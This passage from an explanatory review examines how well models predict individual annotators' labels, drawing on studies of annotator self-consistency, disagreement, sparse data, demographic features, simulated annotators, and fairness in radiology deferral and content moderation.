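| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 84% |
| Does a word refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 89% |

The difference between the first two columns indicates how much a personal model could add. If everyone had the same tendencies, people would agree with each other as often as with themselves. The difference is largest, at 14 points, for judging whether one sentence follows from another, which many researchers consider objective.

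These limits are probably too low for ordinary data, because the researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. They found that the 16 people were about equally consistent, repeating between 67.5% and 81.5% of their labels. They also searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves.

Experts can be inconsistent too. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each one of seven functions, such as "contact" or "exchange". The reader did this three times, five weeks to ten months apart. Agreement between the labels from different rounds was only 0.17 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though the reader had invented the categories.

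In two of the myths, the reader assigned much the same sequence of functions in each attempt but often started a function one step earlier or later. A model that had learned this reader's habits could predict the sequence and still get many individual labels wrong.

### People who disagree with others

Lowmanstone and colleagues looked for the kinds of people whom models predict badly. Their 46 datasets contain ratings of English texts for qualities such as offensiveness, humour and politeness. The 15 methods belong to six families:

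- simple averages
- two families of recommender methods, which find patterns in who gave which rating
- networks with a shared text encoder and an output head for each annotator
- networks with a larger personal part between a shared encoder and a shared output layer
- a general-purpose model for filling in tables

They measured each person's disagreement as the average share of other annotators who gave the same text a different rating. They measured sparsity as the share of texts that the person had not rated. They then fitted this equation to the prediction errors:

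error = α + β₁ · disagreement + β₂ · sparsity + γ · log(1 + test labels) + remainder.

Each combination of method and dataset has its own α, so the equation compares people within one dataset whose ratings came from the same method. The error is the mean squared error divided by the square of the rating scale's range. Disagreement, sparsity and the logarithm are measured in standard deviations.

An annotator whose disagreement was one standard deviation higher had a mean squared error 0.025 higher (95% interval 0.016 to 0.033), which is equivalent to 250 on a scale from 0 to 100. If the typical error for an average annotator were 25 points, it would be about 30 for this one. The relationship persisted when the researchers left out any one family of methods, so it doesn't arise only because averages are bound to fit unusual people badly.

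The result has two possible explanations. Models may fail to learn the views of people who consistently disagree with the majority. Or some of the people who disagree may be careless, and no model could predict their labels well. Suppose two annotators each disagree with their colleagues 40% of the time on a two-class task. When they label the same items again, one repeats 95% of their own labels and the other 60%. A perfect model could predict at least 95% of the first person's labels, but at most 72% of the second's. Lowmanstone and colleagues had no repeated labels to separate these cases, so they could identify who is at risk of bad predictions, but not how many of those predictions could be better.

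### Why people with few labels did no worse

Sparsity was not significantly associated with error. An increase of one standard deviation in sparsity went with a change in error of 0.001 (95% interval −0.001 to 0.003). Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that people who care about privacy could therefore withhold data without getting much worse predictions, but note that a correlation can't confirm this.

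Extra labels may still help, because the study compares different people, and those who label a lot may differ from those who label little. For instance, someone who works quickly to earn more may supply many labels that are hard to predict. The direct test would be to delete some of one person's labels, retrain the model and see whether its predictions for that person get worse.

The sparsity measure also barely distinguishes between people with few labels. In a dataset of 10,000 texts, going from 20 labels to 40 lowers sparsity from 99.8% to 99.6%, while going from 2,000 to 4,000 lowers it from 80% to 60%. The second change counts as 100 times as large in the equation, though the first may give a model more information about the person. The analysis also weights each person by their number of test labels. Only 5% of the ratings were for testing, so someone with 20 labels would have about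 one test label and hardly affect the result.

Most of the methods also share information between people, which makes a person's own labels less important. None of the methods trained a separate text model on one person's labels alone. Fully separate models probably degrade more when labels are scarce, as in Belay and colleagues' clustering study.

Personal output heads can also have too little training data. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) used a hate speech dataset with about ten training labels for each of 2,315 people. A shared network with a head for each person had an F1 score of 60.8 out of 100. Two models that ignored the annotator's identity scored about 70, although they used different text encoders.

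Choosing the right examples may matter more than having many. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) predicted how Reddit users would judge other people's conduct. Giving the model five of a user's past comments, chosen for their similarity to the new case, worked better than giving it many or all of the user's posts. But the five were chosen from everything the user had written, and someone who had written only five comments might have none that were relevant.

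### Does demographic information help?

A new annotator's age, gender or education is available before they have labelled anything, and groups sometimes differ in how they label. In a study of possibly sexist tweets, *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), the odds that a Black annotator would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a White annotator. Gender and age made no significant difference, and the content of the tweet mattered more than who labelled it.

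Even a large group difference can mislead about an individual. In the same study, annotators from Africa had 0.06 times the odds of calling a tweet sexist compared with annotators from the comparison region. If the effects of race and region multiply, a Black annotator from Africa has about a third of the odds of a White annotator from the comparison region (5.5 × 0.06 = 0.33). A model given only the annotator's race would raise its prediction for this person when it should lower it.

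Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether demographic information helps when a model is also given the annotator's identity. They combined five datasets with 147,297 labels from 2,614 people in the United States. They then trained an eight-billion-parameter language model to predict each person's ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. The model received the text either alone or with the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), ID number, or both.

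For new texts by known annotators, demographic information improved the predictions a little, and the annotator's ID improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID made no substantial difference. Neither helped noticeably for annotators who were not in the training data.

The researchers then examined why demographics had helped with known annotators. The gains were largest for people whose combination of attributes was unique in the test data, and there were no consistent gains for people with common combinations. If only one annotator is a Black woman in her sixties with a doctorate, that description identifies her. The model had apparently learned how particular people rate, rather than how their backgrounds affect ratings.

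Zhang and Çöltekin reached the opposite conclusion with a model that combines more attributes, including political views. They report large gains over a text-only model, but the next table shows how strongly those gains depend on the network that converts the text into numbers. The scores are F1 for individual labels.

| Text encoder | Hate speech: text only | Hate speech: with demographics | Toxicity: text only | Toxicity: with demographics |
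|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 41.5 | 72.5 | 48.6 | 64.5 |
| BERT | 69.8 | 70.8 | 59.3 | 62.9 |
| RoBERTa | 70.2 | 71.0 | 61.3 | 64.5 |

The gain on hate speech is 31 points with the first encoder and about one point with the others. With the first encoder, the text-only model had learned almost nothing. Of the labels it predicted to be "hateful", 43.8% were correct, compared with 42.6% for random guessing. The gains of three to four points on toxicity are more credible. The study doesn't compare its results with those of a shared model that uses annotator embeddings, so it can't show whether demographics improve predictions beyond what past labels provide.

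Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, present the best case for using demographics. Their model chooses two or three of several small networks for each prediction, partly according to the annotator's background. On a toxicity dataset with 17,172 annotators, it beat every other model in every demographic group, and only 40% of the annotators overlapped between training and testing. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, where background had little influence, it did worse than a fine-tuned language model. The model also receives each annotator's identity and has a different design from the other models, so demographics may not explain its success.

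One of the simpler methods in that study used only the pattern of who gave which rating, without text or demographics. All the test texts were new, so for known annotators it could rely on little more than their general rating habits. It was usually the worst method, but on ratings of doctor-patient conversations it beat the language model that received the text and the annotator's demographics. A few past labels therefore seem more useful than a demographic profile for predicting a known annotator, though the evidence is mixed for new annotators.

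### Simulated and real annotators

Many of the encouraging results with few labels come from simulated annotators, who are more predictable than real people. Suppose a simulated annotator guesses at random on two of ten classes and is always right on the rest. A model that predicts an error on those two classes and a correct label on the others will be right for 98% of items, because the guesses are wrong nine times out of ten.

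The next table compares the two kinds of evidence for several claims.

| Claim | Simulated annotators | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Ten labels are enough to combine a person's answers with a classifier's | not needed | Kerrigan and colleagues found this for an average worker, not for individuals |
| Twelve labels from one person are enough to train a useful deferral system | Hemmer and colleagues had good results with 120 labels | Hemmer and colleagues had good results with one radiologist |
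| A dozen labels show which items a person will get wrong | not tested with so few | unresolved, as the radiologist's scores may be no better than always predicting "right" |
| A shared model can adapt to a newcomer from a context set | Tailor and colleagues and Ramgolam and colleagues had good results | Strong and colleagues had good results with distorted photographs |
| Sharing predicts individuals better than separate models do | Alves and colleagues found no clear difference | Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues found a gain, with about 4,800 labels per person |

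For a new radiologist, the most important claim is that a model can predict that person's particular mistakes from a handful of labels. Tests on real people come close to settling this but don't. A convincing test would give a model 10, 20 or 50 labels from each of many real annotators, then check whether it predicts each person's mistakes on new items better than a group average does.

Language models can also simulate annotators, but they are a doubtful substitute for people. When Xu and colleagues prompted one to rate texts as a person with a given background would, its ratings matched human ones only moderately well. Xu and Jurgens report that such descriptions explain little of the variation between people, and that language models show less disagreement than humans do. In Shvets's experiment, language models' repeat labels agreed with their first ones at 0.50 to 0.85, compared with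 0.17 to 0.29 for the human reader, partly because the models repeated the task almost immediately. Still, a method that needs 20 labels to learn the habits of such a consistent annotator may need many more for a person.

### When an unusual annotator is right

Bad predictions do the most harm to people who disagree with their colleagues for good reason, like the radiologist in the earlier example who spots faint tumours that the others miss. Suppose they all read the same 200 scans, 20 of which show such tumours. The radiologist finds 18 of the 20, the colleagues find none, and nobody makes any other mistakes. The radiologist is then right on 99% of the scans and each colleague on 90%. If the hospital takes the majority's label as the ground truth, however, the radiologist scores 91% and the colleagues score 100%.

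| | True accuracy | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| The unusual radiologist | 99% | 91% |
| Each colleague | 90% | 100% |

A deferral system trained on these labels would send cases with faint tumours to the people who miss them. Better ground truth would correct the labels, but a shared model might still predict that this radiologist makes the same mistakes as everyone else. The system would then rarely send them cases with faint tumours, so the error could persist.

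In content moderation, the harm may also fall on the annotators. Companies often check work by comparing people's labels, but Zampieri, Homan and Khuda Bukhsh point out in *ARTICLE* that poor work is hard to distinguish from sincere disagreement. A moderator who recognises an insult that others don't know could lose work for labelling it correctly. The training data would then contain fewer labels like theirs, which would make the next model worse at predicting similar people.

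Asking annotators to label some items twice is an easy first check of their consistency. Of the two annotators who disagree with their colleagues 40% of the time, one repeats 95% of their own labels and the other repeats 60%. If each labels 20 items twice, and the company counts 17 or more matches as consistent, it has less than a 2% chance of misjudging each of them. This can protect a consistent dissenter from being dismissed as careless. But people can be consistently wrong, so where a correct answer exists, someone also has to check the disputed items against later evidence, such as biopsies.

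Most datasets contain too little data to check whether models serve a minority group fairly. Zhang and Çöltekin's test data had 64 hate speech labels from non-binary annotators and more than 10,000 from men and women. An accuracy of 70% measured on 64 labels has a margin of error of about 11 points, so a serious disadvantage could go unnoticed. Zhang and Çöltekin therefore warn against reading much into their model's similar scores for these groups.

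Measuring a gap also doesn't settle whether it is acceptable. Xu and Jurgens find that most fairness evaluations in this field report differences between groups without stating what result would count as fair. A hospital could set a rule in advance, such as reviewing the system's predictions for any radiologist whom the group average predicts better than the system does. To apply the rule, it would need labels on scans chosen independently of the system. Assigning each radiologist two random scans a day would provide 100 such labels per person after ten working weeks.
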